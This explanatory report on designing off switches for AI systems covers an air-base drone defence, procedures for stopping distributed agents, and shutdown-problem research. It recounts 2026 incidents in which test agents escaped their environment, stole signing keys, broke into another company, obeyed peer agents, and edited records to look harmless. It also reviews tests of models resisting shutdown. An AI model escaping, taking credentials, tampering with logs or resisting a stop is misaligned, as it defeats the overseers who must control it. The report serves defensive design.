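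The base can avoid much of this conflict by locking and guarding the control room and requiring no password for the switch. The equipment automatically adds a code to any stop order or renewal sent by radio, so the operator still only has to press a button.

### The air base's lease

The base uses different leases for the launcher and the interceptors. A long lease would gain little on the gate's three enable lines, because they are cables, which are hard to jam, and a break is likely to last. The console sends a pulse along each line every tenth of a second, and the gate counts a line as live only if it has carried a pulse in the last half-second. This half-second limit fits within the 1 second that the time budget allows for the order to take effect.

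The console also works as a dead-man control. Every ten minutes it prompts for a key press, and it stops sending pulses if it gets none within a minute. This check does not show that anyone is watching the tracks, but it prevents the system from running all night with nobody at the console.

Only one console at a time may renew the lease. If two could, the second would keep renewing it after someone pressed the switch on the first. The Department of Defense guide similarly recommends that one operator keep positive control during a handoff between operators.

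For interceptors in flight, the base chooses a 4-second lease, renewed every half-second. If the radio link fails just as an operator presses the switch, the stop can take up to 4 seconds longer. Under the earlier distribution of stop times, this delay raises the share of stops that come too late to divert the interceptor from 1.2% to 2.7%. A 2-second lease would limit that share to 1.8%, and an 8-second lease would raise it to about 6%.

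The main reason to prefer 4 seconds to 2 is that the drone may carry a jammer. A radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so the jammer's signal gets stronger relative to the base's as the interceptor approaches the drone. The Range Commanders Council requires newer termination receivers to reject any interfering signal with less than 80% of the real signal's power. As an approximation, we can assume that the interceptor's link fails when the two signals are equally strong.

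The interceptor flies 2,200 metres in 20 seconds, or 110 metres per second, and closes on the drone at 150. If the base transmits with k times the jammer's power, the link fails s seconds before impact, where

2,200 − 110s = √k × 150s

If the base and the jammer transmit with equal power, the interceptor loses the base's signal 8.5 seconds before impact. If the base transmits with ten times the jammer's power, this happens 3.8 seconds before impact. The interceptor cannot turn away in its last 3 seconds, so it doesn't matter if the lease expires during that time. For a 2-second lease to last until those final 3 seconds, the base must transmit with nearly five times the jammer's power. With a 4-second lease, it needs less than twice the jammer's power.

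A powerful jammer on the ground could still cut the link from launch, so the base ties the silence rule to the crew's selector, and each interceptor stores the rule at launch. In the normal setting, an interceptor turns away when its lease lapses, because friendly aircraft are probably flying. In both raid settings it continues to its target, because otherwise one jammer could turn back every interceptor while thirty drones got through.

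If interceptors continue after losing the link, up to 20 may be in the air with no way to recall them in the "raid" setting. The crew can still stop further launches by cable, and about two-thirds of needed stops come during the hold window, before stopping depends on radio. The "close raid" setting has no hold window, so if the enemy is jamming, an interceptor cannot be recalled once it launches. In that setting, the limit of one launch every 5 seconds keeps the number in the air to about four.

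Interceptors launched by the AI also have a simple form of autonomous termination. In every setting, they turn away if they enter a runway zone that was active at launch or have flown for more than 25 seconds. This works without a link, but each interceptor must know its own position.

The normal setting is still vulnerable to a single drone with a strong jammer. The interceptor launches 25 seconds after detection and turns away by second 29, which the crew can see on radar. The last useful launch is at second 55, so they have 26 seconds to switch to the "raid" setting and fire another interceptor by hand. A manual launch takes about 10 seconds.

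## Stopping AI agents that run on many machines

The air base can stop its AI at one point because every launch must pass through the gate. Software agents often act through dozens of online services and have no such point. Suppose the base also uses an agent to order spare parts. The agent's language model runs on a cloud company's servers, and a program on one of the base's computers sends it requests and carries out the actions it returns. The agent starts ordering engines that nobody needs, and an operator ends the program.

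Orders may keep coming after someone stops the agent's main program. According to guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies, some agents start sub-agents, separate programs that each work on part of the task. These can keep running after the program that started them stops. The agent may also have scheduled a job for the evening that will run even if the agent no longer exists, and suppliers may already have its emails. If the base keeps a second copy on standby, that copy is designed to take over the unfinished work. Some programs also switch to another model when the usual one stops responding, so cutting off one model may only change which model places the orders.

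Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that the system was not stopped in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, agents mostly had no technical stopping mechanism, while the gap for economic and informational harms was mostly legal or institutional. Two language models sorted the incidents, so the split is approximate, but it suggests the engineering for stopping agents is still a weak point.

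### Why numbers matter

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing worked together to get out of their test environment, Perez recounts. Some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If a stop order reached each of 1,200 agents with 99.9% reliability, and the failures were independent, the chance of stopping them all would be

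0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30

At least one agent would keep running seven times in ten, and one agent that can start others may be enough to restart the activity.

Agents can also multiply faster than people can shut them down. Suppose 200 agents are running, each starts another every ten minutes on average, and the responders' script can shut down 15 a minute. The agents start 20 new ones a minute, so their number grows. If the responders first block new starts, the same script shuts down all 200 in about 13 minutes.

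The stop time runs until the last machine has stopped. In Google's June 2025 outage, the off control took about 15 minutes to reach every region once it was ready. Cloud companies usually introduce changes gradually to limit the damage from a faulty one. A stop command needs a faster route, which the company must test especially carefully because a faulty stop would also reach every machine at once.

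### The procedure

A stop for an agent like the one ordering parts has six steps:

1. Stop new work. Block new agents, sub-agents and scheduled jobs, and turn off automatic restarts and any switch to a backup model.
2. Revoke credentials, meaning every password, key and login session the agent could use.
3. Cut the agent's access to the network and to the model.
4. Cancel queued actions, such as unsent emails and orders awaiting dispatch.
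5. Confirm the stop from records that the agent could not have changed.
6. Repair what the agent did, and restart in stages.

Responders revoke credentials before cutting the network because revoked credentials stop working everywhere, even on machines the responders don't know about, while a network block covers only known machines. With preparation, one command can start the first three steps together.

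The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of unsanctioned activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. In *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, Turner reports the agency's warning that, besides stopping the AI process, responders may have to restrict network access and interrupt the link between the agents and the model.

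Operators need to cut off both the model and the network, because cutting off only one leaves something running. If they cut off only the model, the agent can't choose new actions, but a script it wrote earlier will keep running. If they cut off only the network, the script can't reach a supplier, but the model may keep directing work on the base's own computers. The NCSC advises organisations to separate the machines that run agents from those that run the model where possible, which makes it easier to cut one off without losing the other.

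### Revoking credentials

Cancelling a password may not end a session already opened with it. Suppose the parts agent logs in to a supplier's website at eight and the operator cancels its password at nine. If the website checks the password only at login, the agent can keep ordering. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe the same weakness in systems that check permissions only once, at start-up. The remedy is to check permission at every action, or at least every few minutes.

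Like leases, short-lived credentials expire on their own, so a 15-minute credential that responders miss works for at most 15 minutes. In the July incident, however, OpenAI's agents obtained anonymous access tokens that lasted a year. The drawback of short-lived credentials is that every agent stops soon after the service that issues them fails.

Each agent also needs its own identity, as the NCSC recommends. Many of OpenAI's research programs shared one credential for Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. When agents share a credential, responders cannot cut off one without cutting off the others, and the logs do not show which agent did what.

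An agent that can make its own credentials is harder to stop. Servers often sign the tokens they issue with a secret key, and anyone who has the key can sign new ones. On 13 July, agents stole Artifactory's signing key. Six days later, agents using a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server, and used it to get administrator access again, according to OpenAI's technical report. Responders in that position have to replace the key, because an agent that has it can sign new tokens after they cancel the old ones. Replacing the key also logs out every legitimate user.

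### Queues, records and repairs

Queued jobs can survive a stop because many queueing programs retry jobs that fail. If the parts agent's evening order fails for lack of a password, the program may keep retrying it until somebody restores access and the order goes through. Responders therefore have to empty the queue before they restart anything.

It is hard to confirm that an agent has stopped, because an idle copy looks the same as a stopped one. Suppose a surviving copy acts at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that it does nothing for t minutes is e^(−t/10), which takes 46 minutes to fall to 1%. For a copy that acts once a day on average, responders would have to wait more than four and a half days. A complete list of running copies is better evidence that the agent has stopped than a period of inactivity.

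The records also have to come from systems the agent can't write to. In a separate incident at a UK government institute in July 2026, somebody challenged an agent, and it then edited its earlier public activity to look harmless. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concludes that organisations should consider keeping independent logs that nobody can alter. For the parts agent, useful records include the suppliers' order books, the network equipment's traffic logs and the cloud company's bill for model use.

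Responders may also need AI tools, prepared in advance, to repair the damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to an openly available model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

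### The OpenAI stop

OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes in unusual detail how slowly the agents were stopped. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, with some safeguards turned off. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board and forbidden internet access | The incident leaders in July did not know of the message board |
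| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Intruders with administrator access to Artifactory, which had crashed | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert about unusual use of Artifactory's access rights | Investigated |
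| 19 July, 17:37 | A link to ExploitGym | Began stopping the active runs |
| 23 July | | Reported all work with that family of models shut down |
| 29 July | One more version of the model, with little traffic | Shut it down |

On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stop. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. They also removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used as a message board.

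The alert did not identify the test responsible, so finding out what to stop probably took some of the time. The hour probably added to the delay too, since the alert arrived at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on a weekend. The NCSC suggests that organisations run agents only in office hours at first, and extend this to nights and weekends once their controls have proved effective.

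On 27 June, responders had traced the activity and understood that the agents were using a server in ways nobody intended, but they let the run continue. That decision looks worse in hindsight, though stopping the run might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face two weeks later. Staff did stop the activity on 5 July and resumed testing two days later with the known routes closed, but agents were on the open internet again just after midnight on 8 July. Staff had repaired the server without understanding that the agents were cooperating. Before restarting a system, operators should know why it misbehaved as well as close the gap it used.

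### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's AI monitors now examine agents' written reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If responders cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company now expects them to pause the activity. On 19 July, this rule would have called for a pause at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. It would also have made the decision of 27 June much harder to justify, since that alert was real.

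This default suits a test because a false stop wastes only some computing time and a researcher's afternoon, but it would not suit the air base's drone defence. Half an hour is also slow compared with the agents, which on 11 July posted working Hugging Face credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first extracting data from its servers. The rule therefore relies on early alerts. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a fairer test.

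The people on call can also fail to answer a page. OpenAI is working on a dead-man control that would end a test automatically if nobody responds within a short time.

### The UK institute's stop

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, stopped its agents much faster the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber test with open internet access. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

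The institute was quick partly because its staff halted all related tests and turned off internal access to the most capable models before investigating. They then spent hours and days reviewing the 122 runs. They also had an easier job than OpenAI's responders, because the agents had not attacked the institute's own systems.

Detecting the unsanctioned activity took much longer than stopping it. The activity had begun on Saturday 25 July, so agents had up to three days before the alert. General security monitoring caught them, and nobody had built a way to monitor the test as it ran. AISI has since added monitoring during evaluations, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

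Ending the runs did not remove what the agents had left online. One agent had posted public offers of cooperation on the software site GitHub, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents in the same test found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove the material and notify the users the agents had contacted. Material left by a stopped agent can help the next one, so responders should clear it before restarting any agents.

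### How much to stop

Responders also have to choose how much to halt. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the "Agent Kill Switch," a commercial product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that offers four levels and blocks the credentials an agent needs.

| What the stop halts | What may carry on | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| One request | The rest of the task | One action is wrong and the reason is clear |
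| One session | The agent's other sessions | One task has gone wrong |
| One agent | Other agents, including sub-agents with their own identity | The fault is in that agent's instructions or tools |
| A whole account | Anything outside the account | Several agents may share the fault, or an intruder may control them |

Stopping only some agents does less damage if the stop was unnecessary, but responders rarely know at first how far a fault extends. They can compare the cost of stopping every agent with the expected cost of letting them run. Suppose a company runs 500 agents, and stopping them all for an hour would cost $20,000. If they share a fault, letting them run for that hour would cost $1 million. The company should stop them all if it thinks the chance of a shared fault is above 2%. The chance will often be higher than that when the agents are copies of the same model with the same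 instructions.

Operators have to build a switch that works at the right level before they need it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not finish restoring access until 1 July. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt tests by workload, type of agent or task, which would have shortened the search on 19 July.

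### Stop orders from an impostor

An operator could tell an agent to stop through the text channel that carries its instructions, but other people and other agents can write there too. OpenAI reports that in the July incident, one agent asked the rest to hold while it prepared to copy data, and others obeyed. Another complained that its peers had ignored its requests to pause. A third stopped because it doubted that an action was allowed, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. None of these agents had authority over the others.

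As with the launcher's lease, a forged order to resume is worse than a forged order to stop. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that attackers can also steal the keys agents use to identify themselves to one another, particularly when organisations share keys between agents or never change them. An order sent with a stolen key looks genuine both to the agent that receives it and in the logs.

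The stop order should therefore go to the ordinary software around the model, which can check a code on the order just as the launcher does. The base could let any member of staff stop the parts agent but require a verified order from a supervisor to restart it. A message to the model can still be useful. For example, the operator might give the agent 30 seconds to finish a half-made database change before revoking its credentials, provided the stop does not depend on the agent complying.

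### Agents that belong to someone else

Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. It could not shut them down because they were running on OpenAI's machines, so it cut off their access by closing the flaw that had let them in, rebuilding the affected computers and replacing the stolen credentials. OpenAI's tests continued for days afterwards. The two companies connected their investigations only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. The NCSC recommends that organisations make their agents' traffic easy to trace, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages, so that a victim knows whom to contact. Website owners could also post text telling visiting agents to leave, but this works only on agents that follow instructions from untrusted sources, which a careful designer would try to prevent.

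Several organisations often control parts of an agent's off switch. The scientists who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on AI safety priorities listed interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents. They found that responsibility is spread across developers, the organisations that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects, so none of them can make agents safe alone. For the parts agent, the base controls the program, the cloud company controls the model, and each supplier controls its own order book. The base should agree with the cloud company and the suppliers on whom to call and how quickly each will act.

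Shutting down data centres is the crudest option. Axios points out that a company can turn off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs across many computers and has no single off switch. Cutting power to a whole building would also stop every unrelated service there, while a copy elsewhere kept running. The nearest real case of stopping a model everywhere is OpenAI's quarantine of its research model. The company ended all training and use of the model, locked its files in restricted storage and removed the other copies. This took from 19 July until at least 29 July, even though only one company was involved and it was willing. CNAS has proposed chips that run only with a valid licence, which would act as a lease on computing power. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but that developers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and every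 country with such chips would have to cooperate.

### The air base's standby computer

The base runs its drone-defence AI on two computers, and the second takes over if the first fails. An operator who tried to stop the AI by shutting down the first computer would only start the second. The off switch works at the gate, so it blocks both computers.

The base must also decide whether a stop keeps or cancels the launch orders waiting at the gate. In the raid of thirty drones, a stop 40 seconds after detection leaves about 15 orders in the queue. Suppose the crew decides at second 45 that the stop was a mistake and turns the AI back on. If the gate had kept the orders, it could launch about ten interceptors before second 55, the last useful moment. If it had cancelled them, the AI would need 5 seconds to decide again and the hold window would add 20, so the first launch would come at second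 70. Switching to the "close raid" setting would then allow two launches in time.

The base still cancels the orders, because they reflect the same choices that made the crew press the switch and nobody can check 15 tracks in five seconds. The gate gives each period of AI authority a number and accepts only orders with the current number. Pressing the switch cancels that number, and the physical reset issues a new one to a single computer. The gate then refuses any order with an old number, whether it comes from the queue, a recording or a computer that somebody forgot to turn off.

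## When the AI system works against the stop

Unlike a press or a train, an AI system that pursues a goal might behave differently when somebody is about to stop it. This is the main technical objection to treating the off switch as ordinary engineering. Danny Hillis had something similar in mind in 2019, when he described programs that found ways around his rules.

### Why staying on can pay

Suppose developers train the base's parts agent to earn a point for every part that arrives on time, without giving it any instinct for survival. If somebody shuts it down at noon, it earns nothing in the afternoon, so anything that delays the shutdown raises its expected score. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The argument applies to almost any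 goal, so researchers expect many different systems to gain from staying on.

Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an AI system need not resist being stopped just because resisting would serve one of its goals. The system may have several goals, and if one of them is respecting people's wishes, its goals can favour stopping on balance. How reassuring this is depends on which goals the system has actually learned, which its developers cannot easily determine.

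### Learning from being stopped

A system can also learn by trial and error to avoid the switch. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, and it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns about 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its designers wanted the outdoor work done and never meant the interruptions to be part of the task. By the same process, a robot could learn to disable its off switch.

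Whether an AI system learns to work against the stop depends on its learning rule. Q-learning values each step by the best action available next. Outdoors, the best action is carrying a box, so going outside keeps its value of about 1 despite the interruptions. Sarsa uses whichever action came next, including forced shutdowns, so it values going outside at about 0.5.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that interruptions don't affect what Q-learning learns in the long run. The same is true of Sarsa after a small change that makes it learn from the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one a person forced on it. The proofs require the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, so at first people can't interrupt it every time. Deleting interrupted episodes from the training data may be easier, but it can introduce its own bias.

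In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested four learning methods in small simulated worlds. Q-learning and a modified Sarsa left an off switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches for whatever behaviour scores highest overall, learned to disable it. In another world, the agent could drink whisky, which made its later moves erratic. Ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky, but Q-learning and the modified Sarsa drank it because they ignored anything that interfered with their actions, including damage they did to themselves.

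Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly towards higher scores, can be made safe in this way. Developers mostly use these methods to train language models by reinforcement, so the proofs don't cover today's agents.

### The shutdown problem

Safe interruptibility concerns what a system learns from past stops, but a system that plans ahead may also act in anticipation of a future stop. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

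An agent will try to prevent a press of the stop button if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects afterward. It will leave the button alone only if it ranks the two outcomes equally, and an agent that can tell good outcomes from bad ones well enough to be useful will seldom do that.

A patient agent, one that gives more weight to future rewards, has a stronger incentive to block the stop button. Suppose an agent earns 1 point in every future period while it runs, and loses 10 points now if it blocks the button. If it values each period at half the one before, its whole future is worth 1 point, so blocking isn't worthwhile. At 95%, its future is worth 19 points, which is more than it would lose by blocking. Long tasks need patient agents, and these have the most to gain from blocking the button.

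Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button to reach them. Thorstad objects that a request can change what an agent prefers, just as a dog that wants to eat something off the pavement drops it when told. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on would do harm. This is a good reply for any system that respects such requests, but developers cannot reliably check whether a trained model does.

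One proposed fix is to train agents to have no preference between long and short runs. Thorstad argues that this wastes useful work. If a long run would earn 100 points and a short one 1, an agent that picks each half the time averages about 50. That loss may be acceptable, since operators usually want to decide for themselves how long a system runs.

A large enough reward for the task outweighs any finite penalty for disobeying. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, according to Perez, that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any such reward. In practice, this means ranking obedience above every other aim.

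### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a more hopeful approach. In their game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The robot tries to do what is good for the person but is unsure what that is.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to the person, and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. So the robot does best here by leaving its off switch working.

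People make mistakes, however. If the person errs with probability p, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p

At p = 0.4 this equals 2, the same as acting. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring them. The break-even point falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring loses its advantage |
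|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With these payoffs, a robot that thinks an action is probably good should defer to a person only if the person makes mistakes less often than the robot expects to. At the air base, an AI 99% sure that a track is a drone would defer only to a crew that is wrong less than 1% of the time, and a tired operator with 8 seconds to judge may well be wrong more often. The AI can also be confident and wrong, which is when the crew most needs the switch.

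Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are more optimistic about the person's judgment, assuming that mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. They accept that some people shouldn't have the switch, such as a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. Designers could make the robot less sure than the evidence warrants so that it defers more, but this would make it less useful.

The game also assumes that the robot aims at the person's good, which is the hardest thing to achieve in practice. It has a single round, and the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

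*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that even with a perfectly rational person, a robot may gain by disabling its switch when neither side sees everything. At the air base, for example, the AI may use sensor data that the crew can't see.

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a person's answer can also mislead the system. In one example, an assistant considers booking a hotel whose value to its user is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant mishears the answer with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so the gain disappears if it mishears about one answer in eighty. Neth adds that a system designed to give extra weight to the worst case may avoid information altogether, which leaves it no reason to ask.

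These results all describe idealised decision-makers. Neth acknowledges that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to their decision rules, which makes Thornley's pessimistic theorems as hard to apply to these models as the hopeful ones. The theorems help identify incentives, but only tests can establish what a particular model does.

### What tests have found

Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that some models interfered with their own shutdown, though much less often in realistic settings. Perez reports interference rates of up to 97% for some models in contrived tests, compared with about 16% in a benchmark of realistic scenarios.

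The rates were lower still in ordinary coding work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on three sets of tasks, and the models failed to stop in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases. The worst model reached 11.7% on one set, while four of the seven stayed at or below 1.1% on all three. Some models kept working even after confirming that the stop request was genuine, and gave unfinished work as the reason.

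Much of this was probably not resistance in any strong sense, since some models doubted that the request was real. But even a failure rate of 1.4% matters when hundreds of agents all have to stop.

Training models to obey stop requests more readily may also make them easier to fool. When models had no way to check who had sent a request, those that obeyed real requests most reliably were also the most likely to obey fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests that Biyani and colleagues planted in its task data. Qwen 3.8 27B, which ignored real requests most often on the same kind of task, stopped for none of the fakes.

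### A stop that needs no cooperation

Instructions and training can make a model more likely to stop, but they do not replace an off switch. The effect of instructions is hard to predict. Thorstad notes that Google DeepMind researchers removed resistance to shutdown in three leading models by giving clearer instructions. In tests that Perez describes, however, most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above the user's.

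The stop therefore has to work whatever the model outputs, as the air base's gate does.

Training still matters, because it affects what the crew sees. Suppose the base's supplier trains the AI with 1 point for each completed interception and nothing for a launch that the crew blocks. If crews block 40% of launches at tracks labelled "possible drone" but only 10% at tracks labelled "drone", the AI averages 0.6 points with the first label and 0.9 with the second. It will learn to use "drone" more often, whatever the radar shows. This happens without anyone intending it, even if the AI has no information about the switch.

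The base therefore requires the supplier to score each label against what the object really was, and never to use the crew's stops as a score. It also keeps the model fixed while in service so the AI can't learn from the habits of the crew on duty.

### What this leaves unsolved

A gate doesn't help if the system gives people bad reasons to leave it running. Perez considers this the most important finding for the law, because the decision to stop a system depends on evidence that the system may be able to manipulate.

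Langlois and Everitt produced a small version of the problem in their third simulated world, where a supervisor blocked an agent from the real task if it exploited a scoring flaw in a simulation. The evolution strategy learned to avoid the flaw in the simulation and exploit it in the real task. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa exploited it in both, so the supervisor consistently caught them. Langlois and Everitt arguably prefer these two algorithms despite their lower scores, because their behavior makes the flaw obvious. By the same logic, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety for a more capable system.

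Independent evidence, such as raw radar tracks or logs that the AI can't edit, makes deception harder. This evidence helps less when people need another AI to interpret it.

A capable system can also do harm before anyone decides to stop it. Sometimes the harm builds up through small steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps ahead. That warning helps if the steps are slow enough for a person to react, but not against a single irreversible action or a route that engineers overlooked, as in the July 2026 incidents.

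Vincent Conitzer, whose proposal Perez discusses, would reverse the incentive by building a system whose main goal is to be switched off. While it is too weak to switch itself off, it does useful work as its second-best option. If it became able to break out of its controls, it would shut itself down. Perez objects that the scheme depends on developers not building anything stronger afterward, which no engineer can guarantee.

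## Helping people notice a bad decision and act on it

The air base's gate can stop the AI whatever the model does, but only after somebody presses the switch. People often don't press it, even when it works. Some never notice the problem. Others notice it but lack the information to judge it, trust the machine more than themselves, or fear being blamed for a needless stop.

### When nobody presses the button

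Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026) reports that more than a dozen people passed the man trapped in the Davis station escalator in February 2026, and that two of them briefly tried to help him but did not press the stop button. The inspector on duty was working through the station's opening checklist. The two who tried to help saw that something was wrong, but they may not have known about the button or thought of it.

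The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and a fellow rider pressed the stop button (Elevator World, *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap*, 2026). The woman hurt her hand. According to Perez, the escalator stopped within about two minutes.

One incident can't show that the campaign worked, because the rider who pressed the button was just ahead of the woman, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and video of the first accident had been in the news. Still, telling people that a button exists and that they may use it costs very little. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalator buttons because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator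 strangled a rider.

Airline pilots know exactly where their controls are, and written company policy usually requires them to go around, which means climbing away and trying again, if an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high near the runway. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). That means about 388 of every 400 unstable approaches continue against the rule.

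Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, drew on surveys of pilots and managers to find out why. Pilots considered the criteria unrealistic and had little awareness of the risks, and managers rarely followed up when crews broke the rule. The pilots' criticism of the criteria had some merit. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, and Blajev and Curtis concluded that parts of the Foundation's guidance might encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. Most unstable approaches presumably end in an ordinary landing, and each such landing makes the rule seem stricter than necessary.

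Blajev and Curtis also estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all airline accidents. That is probably too high, because they apply a figure for aircraft that ran off the runway to every accident during approach and landing. But they make a good case for automatic alerts, which mean the pilot doesn't have to decide whether the approach counts as unstable. They think such alerts might do more than any other measure at airlines that can install them. They also want managers to follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew.

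### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires unless an operator stops it, so it closely resembles the air base's system.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. A Patriot crew's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The battery sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and when no answer came, the crew fired.

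The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how little information the battery crew had. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, so they could also match an aircraft coming in to land. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault unknown to its aircrew. The battery had never loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew could not see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

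The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its changing flight path would have led the computer to reclassify it. But a longer hold window alone might not have been enough, because the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command had concluded the crew followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense".

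The second shootdown happened after commanders had added a safeguard. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades and helped investigate the incidents, describes it in *Patriot Wars*. Commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing several batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile, but the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

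The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. A display showing "launcher will fire when ready" might well have saved the pilot.

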